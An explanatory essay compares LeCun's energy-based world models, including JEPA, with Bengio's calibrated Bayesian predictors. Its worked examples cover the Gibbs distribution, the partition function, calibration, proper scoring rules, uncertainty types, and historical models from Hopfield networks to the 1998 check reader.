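# Energy-based and calibrated probabilistic world models, and what each means for trustworthy prediction

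## What are energies, probabilities and calibration?

A world model is a learned model that predicts future or unobserved states of the world from available information, often including a proposed action. A robot's world model might use a few seconds of camera images and a planned arm movement to predict where the cup on the table will end up. Two computer scientists have proposed different ways to build such models. Yann LeCun, of New York University, wants to rate possible predictions with an energy function, a learned number that is low when a prediction fits the situation and high when it does not. Yoshua Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, wants a model that outputs probabilities and approximates a Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that result from updating a prior over hypotheses with the data. Judging whether either kind of model deserves trust requires a few ideas from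 probability and statistics, most of them older than deep learning.

### World models and energy functions

Some definitions of a world model are broader than others. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, describe a module that predicts possible future states of the world given actions proposed by another module. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes the action optional and does not specify what the model predicts, which could be pixels, objects or just rewards. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) is stricter and requires a world model to capture how things change under the robot's actions, so generating plausible video is not enough. Bengio's predictor broadens the term in a different way, since it gives probabilities for almost any kind of statement, including mathematical conjectures. Comparing the two designs requires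 the broad sense of the term.

Write x for what the model has to go on and y for a candidate answer. An energy function F(x, y) takes both and returns one number. In Dawid and LeCun's driving example, snow on the road and slow driving make a compatible pair, so their energy should be low. Prediction is then a search. The computer holds x fixed, tries different values of y, and keeps the one with the lowest energy:

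ŷ = argmin_y F(x, y)

To find the answer with the lowest energy, a model can check each one if the list is short. If y is continuous and F is smooth, it can start from a guess and follow the slope downhill. For example, if F(x, y) = (y − x²)² and x = 3, the energy is 36 at y = 3, 1 at y = 8 and 0 at y = 9, so the prediction is 9. Several answers can tie for the lowest energy, which is useful when more than one future is possible. In LeCun's preferred design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the energy is a distance between the target's learned representation and the model's prediction of that representation.

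Only the order of the energies matters in this search, so doubling every energy and adding five would still give the same y. Dawid and LeCun acknowledge the drawbacks of this approach: energies have arbitrary units, the outputs of two separately trained models can't be compared directly, and uncertainty becomes hard to interpret.

### From energies to probabilities

The usual bridge from energies to probabilities is the Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics:

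P(y|x) = exp(−βF(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(−βF(x, y′)) over all possible answers y′

The exponential turns every energy into a positive weight, with larger weights for lower energies. The partition function Z(x) is the sum of these weights, or their integral if y is continuous. Dividing each weight by Z(x) makes the results sum to one, so the model is normalized. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly differences in energy affect the probabilities.

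Suppose the robot's arm movement has three possible outcomes: the cup stays put (energy 0), slides (energy 1) or breaks (energy 3). With β = 1, the weights are 1, 0.368 and 0.050. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z = 1.418, gives the middle column of probabilities below.

| Outcome | Energy | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays put | 0 | 0.547 | 0.705 | 0.879 |
| Slides | 1 | 0.331 | 0.259 | 0.119 |
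| Breaks | 3 | 0.122 | 0.035 | 0.002 |

The energies and the ranking are the same in all three columns, but the chance of a broken cup falls from 12% to 0.2% as β rises. An owner who tolerates a 1% risk would forbid the movement at β = 0.5 or 1 and allow it at β = 2. Adding a constant to all the energies does not change the probabilities, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels.

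The scale therefore has to be fixed, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) builds it into the energy itself by defining the density as proportional to exp(−E). This amounts to setting β = 1, so the energy is a negative log probability up to a constant. An energy in LeCun's sense need not be tied to probability in this way. The two usages are easy to confuse because they share a word and a formula.

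Computing Z is easy for three outcomes, but a black-and-white picture of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and video has far more. Dai and Du describe Z, the partition function, as often unknown and intractable. The ratio of two probabilities can be computed without Z because it depends only on β and the difference in energy. At β = 1, for example, the cup is e³, or about 20, times as likely to stay put as to break. Sampling methods use such ratios to draw outcomes from the distribution without computing Z, but a ratio alone does not give the probability of either outcome.

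### Density is not the probability of an event

Harm can usually occur in more than one way. Suppose the cup can break in twenty distinguishable ways, each with energy 3. Staying put still has the lowest energy, and each way of breaking is still twenty times less likely. At β = 1, however, Z rises to 2.364, and the twenty breakages together have a probability of 0.42, about the same as staying put. This total is the event probability, which is the combined probability of all outcomes in which the stated event occurs. We cannot determine it from the lowest energy or from the energy of any one bad outcome.

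When y is continuous, the Gibbs formula gives a density, which is probability per unit of y, so its value depends on the unit used. Suppose a model predicts that a car will travel at between 10 and 30 metres per second, with all speeds equally likely. The density is 1/20, or 0.05, everywhere in that range. In kilometres per hour, the range is 36 to 108 and the density is 1/72, or about 0.014. The probability that the car is going faster than 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) is one half in either unit.

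A change of units rescales every density by the same factor, but other changes of coordinates can alter which outcomes look likely. Suppose the same car is described by its stopping distance. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, a speed of v metres per second gives a distance of v²/10 metres, so the range is 10 to 90 metres. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, give the general conversion rule, in which the new density is the old density divided by the factor by which the new coordinate stretches the space at that point. Here the factor is v/5, which is 2 for the slowest car and 6 for the fastest. The densities become 0.025 and 0.008 per metre, so the slowest car now looks three times as "likely" as the fastest, although it is no more probable than before. The probability of a stopping distance above 40 metres is still one half, the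 same as the probability of a speed above 20 metres per second. Le Lan and Dinh also show that, under weak assumptions, a suitable change of coordinates makes any density completely flat. Low density alone therefore cannot mark an outcome as abnormal, even if the density model is perfect.

Energies have a similar problem. If an energy function is constant over the car's possible speeds, it stays constant when each stopping distance is given the energy of the corresponding speed. But the Gibbs formula now spreads probability evenly over 10 to 90 metres, so the chance of needing more than 40 metres rises from 50% to 50/80, or 62.5%. An energy function over a continuous quantity determines event probabilities only once someone has also chosen β and the coordinates in which to measure volume.

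### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happens. The standard check is to group forecasts by stated probability and count how often the events in each group happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this at the US Weather Bureau with 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or above. The forecasts ranked the occasions in roughly the right order, but the probabilities themselves were off, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

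A calibrated forecast can still be unhelpful. In Brier's worked example, it rains on three days out of ten. Someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated over those days but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such base-rate forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning the concentration of the forecasts themselves. They think a forecaster should aim for as much sharpness as calibration allows. In safety work, if one action in a thousand does harm, a check that assigns every action a 0.1% risk is calibrated, but it will block either every action or none, depending on its threshold.

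Calibration is also a property of groups of forecasts. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) observe in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her particular case, not how reliable the test is on average.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery treat the number as a reward. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that most of the newer literature treats it as a penalty, as do the formulas below. The review also notes that "score" in statistics usually means the gradient of the log density. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating her true belief, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

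The two classic strictly proper scoring rules are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores are twice as large.

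Now let a forecaster believe that the chance of rain is 0.3 and consider stating p. Her expected Brier penalty is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

The squared term vanishes only at p = 0.3. Saying either 0.1 or 0.5 raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.25. Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression is −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 0.3. The two rules differ at the extremes. If she says 0, her expected Brier penalty is 0.30, but her expected logarithmic penalty is infinite. This makes the logarithmic score attractive to anyone who cares about rare disasters.

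Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. Suppose the forecaster's reward equals the probability she gave to what happened. Her expected reward is 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 − 0.4p, so she does best by reporting 0 instead of 0.3. Accuracy also lacks the property. It counts a forecast as right if the likelier answer comes true, so every p below one half earns the same expected reward. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) therefore classes it as proper but not strictly proper. Training for accuracy alone doesn't reward a model for distinguishing a 1% risk from a 40% one.

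Proper scores also measure how well forecasts tell cases apart, which calibration alone does not. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that each proper score splits into a calibration loss and a refinement loss, which is roughly the loss from failing to tell one case from another. In Brier's ten-day example, forecasting 0.3 every day scores 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and all of it is refinement loss. Forecasting 0.2 every day scores 0.44, and the additional 0.02 is the calibration loss, 2 × (0.3 − 0.2)². The actual forecasts in his table, which did distinguish wet days from dry ones, scored 0.19.

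A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report what they believe, but those beliefs can be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) stress in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the best action under one's own beliefs need not be good when judged against reality. Scoring can also take a lot of computation. For a Gibbs distribution, the logarithmic score equals βF(x, y) + ln Z(x), so computing it requires the partition function Z(x), although some proper rules avoid Z.

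### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of one half can express two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer 50% in both cases. Her uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, since it comes from chance in the process itself and no ordinary information will reduce it. Her uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge, and she can remove it by checking a dictionary.

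A common formula separates the two by measuring uncertainty as entropy, in bits. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the prediction. The aleatoric part is the entropy that would remain, on average, if one knew which hypothesis was true, and the epistemic part is the rest. Both predictions have a total of 1 bit. For a coin known to be fair, all of it is aleatoric. For the word, knowing the true hypothesis would determine the answer, so no entropy would remain and the whole bit is epistemic.

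Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have used each term for several different quantities, and that with limited data this formula can badly misestimate how much uncertainty more data would remove. They prefer to start from the decision at stake and ask how much new data would reduce the expected loss. The distinction still matters in practice when someone can decline to answer or wait, because looking up the word would help and studying the coin would not. If she must answer at once, the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant.

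### What to ask of a predictor

People who rely on a predictor may want three things from it: a bound on harm, an accurate report of uncertainty, and no answer when it lacks the information to predict reliably. The bound is on an event probability, so it has to cover every way the harm could happen.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, combine energies, probabilities and calibration in one design. They call a predictor honest if its outputs are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and are determined by the prior, the type of model and the data, without regard to the answer's consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much doing so would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, compared with staying silent. If the increase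 exceeds a set threshold, the system outputs a "no prediction" symbol instead of the probability, which can trigger a safe fallback.

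## How did the two approaches grow out of the same models?

In the 1990s LeCun and Bengio built a system that read bank checks. It scored possible readings with energies and converted the scores into probabilities only at the last step. They drew on neural networks from the 1980s whose mathematics came from physics. The history of these models is largely about how to handle the partition function Z, the sum used to convert energies into probabilities.

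### Energy without probabilities

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a memory that could return a whole item from a fragment, such as a full journal reference from "& Wannier, (1941)". His network consists of units that are either on (V = 1) or off (V = 0), with a connection of strength T_ij between units i and j. At random moments each unit adds up the strengths of its connections to the units that are on. It switches on if the total is above a threshold, usually zero, and off if it is below. Hopfield set the strengths so that the patterns he wanted to store would be stable. When connections are equally strong in both directions, he could define an energy

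E = −½ Σ T_ij V_i V_j

and show that no switch ever raises it. The network moves downhill until it reaches a local minimum, where it stays.

None of this requires Z. The energy explains why the network settles, and the state it settles into is the answer. In Hopfield's simulations with 30 units and five stored patterns, about 85% of random starts ended in a stored pattern or its exact inverse. Another 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Those states are energy minima too, so a user can't tell whether the network has found a memory just because it has settled.

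### Boltzmann machines and the price of Z

In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) kept this kind of energy but made the units' updates random. In their network a unit switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is the amount by which switching it on lowers the energy. The temperature T is the inverse of β in the Gibbs formula. Units sometimes switch in a way that raises the energy, which lets the network escape from poor minima. If the network runs long enough at a fixed temperature, it reaches equilibrium and visits each overall state with its Gibbs probability.

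The machine can run without anyone computing Z, but training is harder. The goal is for the network, running freely, to produce patterns as often as they occur in the data. The log probability of a state is −E/T − ln Z, and every connection strength w_ij affects Z. The slope of the log probability is

∂ ln P / ∂w_ij = (s_i s_j − p′_ij) / T

Here s_i s_j is 1 if units i and j are both on in that state and 0 otherwise, and p′_ij is the probability that both are on when the network runs freely. The p′_ij term comes from ln Z and is an average over all possible states, which Ackley and colleagues estimated by sampling.

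Their training therefore alternates between two phases. The program first fixes the network's visible units to a training pattern, lets the "hidden" units reach equilibrium, and counts how often each pair of units is on together. Then it releases the visible units and counts again. It strengthens a connection if its two units were on together more often in the first phase, and weakens it if they were on together more often in the second. This lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the patterns the network produces on its own.

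The method worked on small problems, but Ackley and colleagues called it very slow. In one test, two groups of four units had to learn to communicate through two hidden units. All 250 runs succeeded, taking a median of 110 learning cycles and a maximum of 1,810. In each cycle, the network had to approach equilibrium many times. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, four of 20 runs had not found all eight codes after 4,000 cycles.

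Patterns that never occur were also a problem, because giving a pattern zero probability requires infinite energy, and so infinitely strong connections. To avoid this, the researchers randomly flipped some of the units in the training patterns. The network then learned the frequencies of the corrupted patterns, so even a perfectly trained network would have given some probability to patterns that never occur.

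Later researchers reduced the computation that Boltzmann machines need. In 1986 Paul Smolensky described a restricted version with connections only between visible and hidden units. A program can then sample all the hidden units at once given the visible ones, and all the visible units at once given the hidden ones. In 2002 Geoffrey Hinton published contrastive divergence, which shortens the free-running phase by starting at a training example and sampling for only a few steps. Training then raises the energy of the state that sampling reached.

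This avoids the wait for equilibrium, but the samples stay close to the data. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006) warn in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* that training is not guaranteed to raise the energy of every low-energy wrong answer. An outcome unlike anything in the data could keep low energy, and the Gibbs formula would then give it far too much probability.

### The check reader

LeCun, Léon Bottou, Bengio and Patrick Haffner described the check reader in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998). The program finds the places on a check where the amount might be and cuts the ink into possible characters. A neural network then gives each piece a penalty for each character it might be, and a grammar removes strings that are not valid amounts. This leaves a graph in which each path is one way of reading the check, and the energy of that reading is the sum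 of the penalties along the path.

The authors "prefer to postpone normalization as far as possible", which in their system meant until the final decision. One reason is that forcing the scores for a piece of ink to sum to one can destroy information. If the piece is half of a 4, every character should get a high penalty, but normalized scores must still divide a total probability of one among the characters. The later "label bias" argument concerns a related fault. The authors also found it slow and awkward to keep the internal quantities normalized during training. They considered a model whose internal variables have no clear probabilistic meaning no less legitimate than one that uses probabilities throughout.

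They kept probabilities for the system as a whole. Different ways of cutting up the ink can produce the same amount, so the program can find an amount's probability by adding up exp(−penalty) over all the paths that give it and dividing by the sum over all paths. Suppose that, of three paths, two read "342" with a penalty of 2.0 each and one reads "842" with a penalty of 1.6. The best single path gives 842, but the two paths for 342 have a combined weight of 0.271, against 0.202 for 842, so 342 has a probability of 57% and 842 has 43%. The number of paths can be enormous, but a standard algorithm computes the sum efficiently by working through the graph one node at a time.

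The bank needed these probabilities because the machine could decline to read a check. Banks considered a machine worth buying if it read half of all checks with less than 1% error and passed the rest to people. The program therefore had to decide which of its answers to accept, and the authors wrote that comparing the unnormalized penalties of two checks to do this "would be meaningless". A long amount, for example, can collect a larger total penalty than a short one just because it has more characters. They used the probability of the chosen answer instead. In the example above, the program would still choose 842, but with a confidence of only 43%, so a strict threshold would send the check to a person.

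The system read 82% of 646 machine-printed business checks correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor also misread 1% but rejected 31%. LeCun and colleagues attribute the improvement to a larger recognizer trained on more data, better use of the grammar and easier tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how much normalizing helped. It also doesn't show that the probabilities were calibrated, because a rejection threshold works as long as the riskier checks get lower probabilities. Z covers only the readings in the graph, so if the program has missed the right part of the check, the probabilities of the wrong readings still sum to one.

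Normalization also prevents a training failure, called collapse in the 1998 paper, that matters for LeCun's later designs. If training only lowers the penalty of the correct reading, the network can succeed by ignoring the image and giving every reading a low penalty. This does not occur in a fully normalized model, because raising one probability necessarily lowers others. Anyone who drops Z has to prevent collapse in some other way.

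### Words and energies, 2003 to 2006

Bengio's best-known work of the following years used a normalized model. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), he and Réjean Ducharme, Pascal Vincent and Christian Jauvin trained a network to predict the next word from the few words before it. The network scores every word in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax is the Gibbs formula with the energy equal to minus the score. The vocabulary had fewer than 18,000 words, so the program could compute Z exactly every time, although scoring all those words took most of the computing time. The paper also sketches a variant that assigns an energy to the context and the candidate word together, and normalizes it in the same way.

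In September of the same year, 2003, LeCun started a research programme on models that need no normalization, according to *Energy-Based Models*, the project page of CBLL, his laboratory at New York University. In *Loss Functions for Discriminative Training of Energy-Based Models*, LeCun and Huang (2005) proposed choosing answers by comparing energies directly, provided that training also raises the energies of wrong answers.

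The 2006 tutorial generalizes this by treating probabilistic models as a special case of energy-based ones, in which Z is finite and training minimizes the logarithmic score, also called the negative log-likelihood. It also sorts problems by how hard Z is to compute. Z is easy to compute for Bengio's next-word model because the sum has few terms. The check reader's sum has exponentially many terms, but its structure makes it manageable. For some problems with large, complicated outputs, there is not even a good approximation of Z.

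LeCun and colleagues concluded that probabilistic modelling "should be avoided when the application does not require it". A robot choosing between steering left and right only needs the better option to have the lower energy. Training can then focus on raising the energy of the lowest-energy wrong answer instead of all the wrong answers, which saves computation. They acknowledge that differences in energy then no longer correspond to ratios of probability, but they consider this unimportant for making decisions. That is true if the robot only has to pick the best answer, but not if it has to weigh a small chance of a serious accident against a likely benefit.

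The tutorial still recommends probabilities when the output goes to a human decision maker or to a separately built system, because energies from different models have no common scale. It also notes that the commercial check reader was trained with negative log-likelihood. Other researchers had claimed that such a system did not define a proper probability distribution over its answers, and LeCun and his co-authors replied that it did.

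### Where the two men stand now

LeCun's present designs descend from another of his early projects. In 1993 he, Jane Bromley and colleagues introduced the Siamese network to check signatures. Two copies of a network with identical weights each process one signature, and the program compares their outputs. In 2005 Sumit Chopra, Raia Hadsell and LeCun used the idea to verify faces, training the network to give a small distance for two photographs of the same person and a large one for photographs of different people. The distance is an energy, and the method doesn't use the normalizing constant Z. JEPA adds a prediction step to this comparison of representations.

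Yann LeCun's June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a world model with JEPA at its core. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a company to develop such models.

LeCun's view has changed since 1998, when he and his co-authors held that the best measure of confidence in an answer was its probability. Dawid and LeCun write of high-dimensional predictions such as video that "we may need to give up the idea of representing probability distributions". The subject has also changed, from checks, which have a finite list of possible readings, to video frames, which don't. But the old reason for normalizing still applies, because a robot that must decide when to ask for help also has to compare its confidence across situations.

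He has also changed his mind about training. The Siamese networks for faces and most of the methods in the 2006 tutorial are contrastive: they raise the energy of wrong examples. He now prefers regularized training, which limits how much of the space can have low energy, because a high-dimensional space contains too many wrong answers to raise the energy of each one.

Their disagreement about Z is narrower than it appears. Dawid and LeCun accept that a model can produce a distribution over the next word, but say that doing so for the next hundred words isn't feasible. Bengio's 2003 model does assign a normalized probability to any particular run of a hundred words, by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the ones before it. But it can't list all the possible runs, so finding the total probability of those that describe an accident, for example, would still require sampling or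 some other approximation.

Bengio also worked on unnormalized models. He studied restricted Boltzmann machines for several years, and in 2009 he and Olivier Delalleau showed that contrastive divergence keeps the leading terms of an expansion of the exact training gradient. From 2021 he and his colleagues developed GFlowNets, which learn to sample objects in proportion to an unnormalized score. One use is amortized Bayesian inference, in which a network learns during training to give approximate answers directly instead of weighing all the hypotheses again for every question.

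He then turned this into a safety proposal. In February 2025 he and his co-authors published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which set out the Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, to build it.

Bengio's 2026 design still uses energies, but it also departs from his earlier work in what he expects of the final probabilities. The check reader's probabilities had to separate readable checks from doubtful ones, and the language model's had to predict text well. Each system relied on a single set of trained weights, so its probabilities did not reflect how many other explanations would have fitted the same data. Bengio now wants probabilities that take those alternatives into account by approximating a Bayesian posterior. In 1998, he and his co-authors credited their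 results to training without "hard to justify" probabilistic principles, which they thought often made systems perform worse. He now considers one such principle, Bayesian inference, essential to making a powerful predictor safe.

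## Why does LeCun want to give up normalized probabilities?

In his position paper, LeCun (2022) treats the energy function as the fundamental object and does not assume that it represents the logarithm of a probability. He and the physicist Anna Dawid gave further reasons in their 2023 notes. The case against normalized probabilities has five premises: the normalizing constant Z is intractable for outcomes such as video, decisions require only a ranking of outcomes, normalizing step by step distorts predictions, maximum likelihood makes the energy function too steep to use, and training on wrong examples takes too much computation in high dimensions. Several of these premises apply only to particular ways of building a probabilistic model.

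### Too many possible videos

Normalizing over the next word is easy, but LeCun argues that it is impossible for a continuous, high-dimensional signal such as video. Predicting a single future doesn't help because, as Dawid and LeCun point out, a network trained to give one answer learns the average of the possible answers, which for images is a blur. LeCun gives the example of a car approaching a fork. If half the cars end up 4 metres to the left and half 4 metres to the right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is 0, where the road divides and no car goes. An energy function can instead have low points at both −4 and +4.

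A probability distribution can have two peaks as well, so the blur is a reason to avoid single guesses and leaves probabilities alone. The objection about Z is stronger, but it applies to energy functions of arbitrary shape. Some models are normalized by construction. An autoregressive model, such as Bengio's language model of 2003, multiplies the probabilities of successive pieces, each given the ones before it:

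P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Each factor has its own small Z, so the product sums to one automatically. A normalizing flow turns simple noise into data through reversible steps and tracks how much each step stretches the space. Dawid and LeCun list normalizing flows among the models with "hard-coded normalization".

Finding the probability of an event in a video still usually takes sampling, as it does with long runs of words. Among 10,000 sampled futures, an accident with a 1% chance will appear about 100 times, but one with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not appear at all. LeCun is therefore right in his first premise that summing over videos is difficult, but this doesn't show that a normalized model of video is impossible.

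### Is a ranking enough?

LeCun (2004) argued for the second premise in lecture slides before the 2006 tutorial, and added that engineers were already breaking normalization with fudge factors, for example by raising one probability to a power before multiplying it by another. Dawid and LeCun give the example of a chess program that explores part of the tree of moves and picks the move with the best score, which doesn't require the scores to sum to one. Without that requirement, designers can also train with losses other than the logarithmic score.

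A ranking of actions is enough to choose an action, but a world model rates outcomes, and a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to determine the best action. Suppose overtaking a truck safely saves time worth 1 unit and a collision has a value of −1,000. If the chance of a collision is 1%, overtaking is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, and the car should stay behind. If the chance is 0.01%, overtaking is worth about +0.9 and the car should overtake. A safe pass is the more likely outcome in both cases, so a model that only ranks the outcomes can't distinguish them. This problem doesn't arise in chess because the rules fix exactly what each move does.

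### Label bias

Dawid and LeCun also consider normalizing the scores harmful because it can cause label bias, which happens when a program normalizes the choices at each step separately instead of over whole sequences.

Suppose a program has to work out a car's route from two pictures taken on board. Road A leads only to a bridge, and road B only to a tunnel. The first picture, taken at the junction, is blurry and slightly favours A. The second clearly shows a tunnel. With β = 1, the energies and probabilities might be:

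| Route | Energy, first picture | Energy, second picture | Total | Normalized at each step | Normalized over routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then bridge | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1% |
| B, then tunnel | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 40% | 99% |

Normalizing at each step turns the energies at the junction into 60% for A and 40% for B. Road A leads only to the bridge, so the bridge must get a probability of one given road A, however badly it fits the second picture. The tunnel also gets a probability of one, given road B. The second picture therefore has no effect, even though it is clear, and the program picks the wrong route.

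The last column is also normalized, and it avoids the error. The check reader of 1998 worked this way, as does the conditional random field, which John Lafferty, Andrew McCallum and Fernando Pereira introduced in 2001 partly to correct label bias. A program that normalizes at each step can also get the right answer if it uses both pictures before it assigns the first probability. A forecast made from what is known now has no later picture to ignore, and the autoregressive formula above is exact.

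The first factor in that formula has to reflect everything that could follow, and in practice a network may estimate it badly. But that is a problem of accuracy, and label bias is not a reason to drop probabilities altogether.

### The infinitely deep canyon

Maximum likelihood training adjusts a model to give the training data the highest possible probability, which is the same as the best logarithmic score. This can go wrong in continuous spaces. Suppose all the training outcomes lie exactly on a line in a plane, and the model spreads its probability around the line in a bell curve of width σ. Halving σ doubles the density on the line, which improves the score of every training point by ln 2, or 0.69, and training can keep halving σ without limit. A point 0.1 away from the line has an energy 0.1²/(2σ²) higher than points on it, which is 0.5 when σ is 0.1, 50 when σ is 0.01 and 5,000 when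 σ is 0.001.

LeCun describes the resulting energy surface as an infinitely deep and infinitely narrow canyon, which is of little use to a program that searches for good answers by following the slope downhill. A prior or a limit on the size of the network's weights keeps the energy smooth. But in his lecture slides *From Machine Learning to Autonomous Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asks why anyone who has to add such a term should still use a probabilistic model.

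One answer is that the regularized model still gives probabilities. In Bayesian inference the prior is part of the method, and Dawid and LeCun acknowledge that a Bayesian setting avoids the problem. Testing on new data also shows when a distribution is too narrow. If real outcomes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.1, a model with σ = 0.001 gets an average penalty of about 5,000 for the misfit, and the best expected score is at σ = 0.1. If outcomes never leave the line, an extremely narrow distribution is correct, and the only problem is that it is hard to search.

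LeCun's alternatives avoid the canyon by stopping early. One is the hinge loss,

L = max(0, F(x, y) − F(x, ŷ) + m)

where y is the observed answer, ŷ is a wrong one and m is a margin chosen by the designer. Once the wrong answer's energy is higher by m, the loss is zero and training leaves the pair alone.

This keeps the energies finite, but it throws away information about frequency. Suppose that cars at a junction turn left with probability p, and that training always contrasts the observed turn with the other one. Let g be the energy of turning right minus the energy of turning left. The average loss is

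p · max(0, m − g) + (1 − p) · max(0, m + g)

For every p between one half and one, the expected hinge loss is smallest when the energy gap g equals the margin m. A junction where 60% of cars turn left therefore gets the same energy gap as one where 99% do. Maximum likelihood with β = 1 would give gaps of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41 for the first junction and 4.6 for the second. No choice of β can recover the two frequencies from the hinge-trained energies, because the gaps are identical.

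### Too many wrong answers

The fifth premise is about how much computation training takes. Maximum likelihood training of an energy-based model is contrastive because it raises the energy of answers sampled from the model, as in the free-running phase of a Boltzmann machine.

LeCun argues that contrastive training scales badly because, in the worst case, the number of wrong examples it needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. On a grid, for example, a point has 2 neighbours in one dimension, 8 in two, 26 in three, 59,048 in ten and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a hundred. If training had to raise the energy of each neighbour separately, it would never finish. LeCun calls this his main reason for rejecting contrastive methods in favour of regularized training.

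Training rarely faces the worst case. Neural networks generalize, so raising the energy of one wrong answer usually raises the energy of similar ones. LeCun notes that sampling can also concentrate on the wrong answers that currently have low energy. The best counterexample is large language models, which have scaled very well and which LeCun himself classifies as contrastive because they learn to restore missing text. His case is stronger for images, where contrastive training must cover a continuous space. Even there, his argument is about the difficulty of learning an energy function, and models that are normalized by construction don't need wrong examples to estimate Z.

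### What the energies lose

Dawid and LeCun admit that without probabilities, uncertainty is hard to understand, and that energies are uncalibrated, with no common unit across models. If one model of traffic gives a collision an energy of 3 and another gives it 5, we can't tell from those numbers alone under which model a collision is more likely.

Their remedy is to design systems whose components don't pass such outputs to one another, which is a severe restriction for a large system. LeCun's 2022 architecture has several sources of cost, including a hard-wired module for basic needs and a trainable critic that predicts future costs. He suggests using a weighted sum of elementary costs, some of which could act as safety limits. Someone then has to choose the weights, which means deciding how many units of one cost equal a unit of another.

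They also allow energies to be converted back to probabilities with the Gibbs formula, "if needed". For energies trained by maximum likelihood, this recovers the distribution that the training was meant to fit. For the hinge-trained energies at the junction, the formula would give the same probability whether the true probability was 60% or 99%.

### How a JEPA works

LeCun's answer to the problem of video is to predict less of it. The joint embedding predictive architecture takes an input x, such as the last few frames from a car's camera, and a target y, such as a frame from a few seconds later. It handles the pair in four steps:

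1. One encoder turns x into a list of numbers, the representation s_x. It may keep the car's position and speed and leave out the leaves on the trees.
2. A second encoder, which may be identical or different, turns y into s_y.
3. A predictor estimates s_y from s_x. It may also receive a planned action and a latent variable z, which stands for whatever x does not reveal.
4. The energy is the distance D between the actual and the predicted representation, using the value of z that fits best:

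F(x, y) = min over z of D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

At the fork, z can have two values, one for each branch. Suppose the representation is the car's sideways position, the predictor gives −4 for left and +4 for right, and D is the squared difference. A car seen at 3.5 has an energy of 56.25 if z means left and 0.25 if it means right, so F is 0.25. A car seen at 0, on its way into the divider, has an energy of 16 for either value of z, so F is 16. The model represents two possible futures without averaging them.

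But F is zero at both −4 and +4, even if 95% of cars turn left. Taking the minimum over z removes any record of how often each value occurs. LeCun deals with this when he turns to planning. He adds a regularizer R(z), which limits how much information z can carry, and converts it into a probability:

P(z) = exp(−R(z)) / Σ exp(−R(z′)) over all values z′

This is the Gibbs formula again, with a sum over two branches instead of all possible videos. The planner samples values of z, predicts a future for each, and looks for actions that minimize the average cost, or a combination of the average and variance, "so as to minimize risk". If z has two values at each step, 20 steps give about a million possible futures, so the planner has to search selectively.

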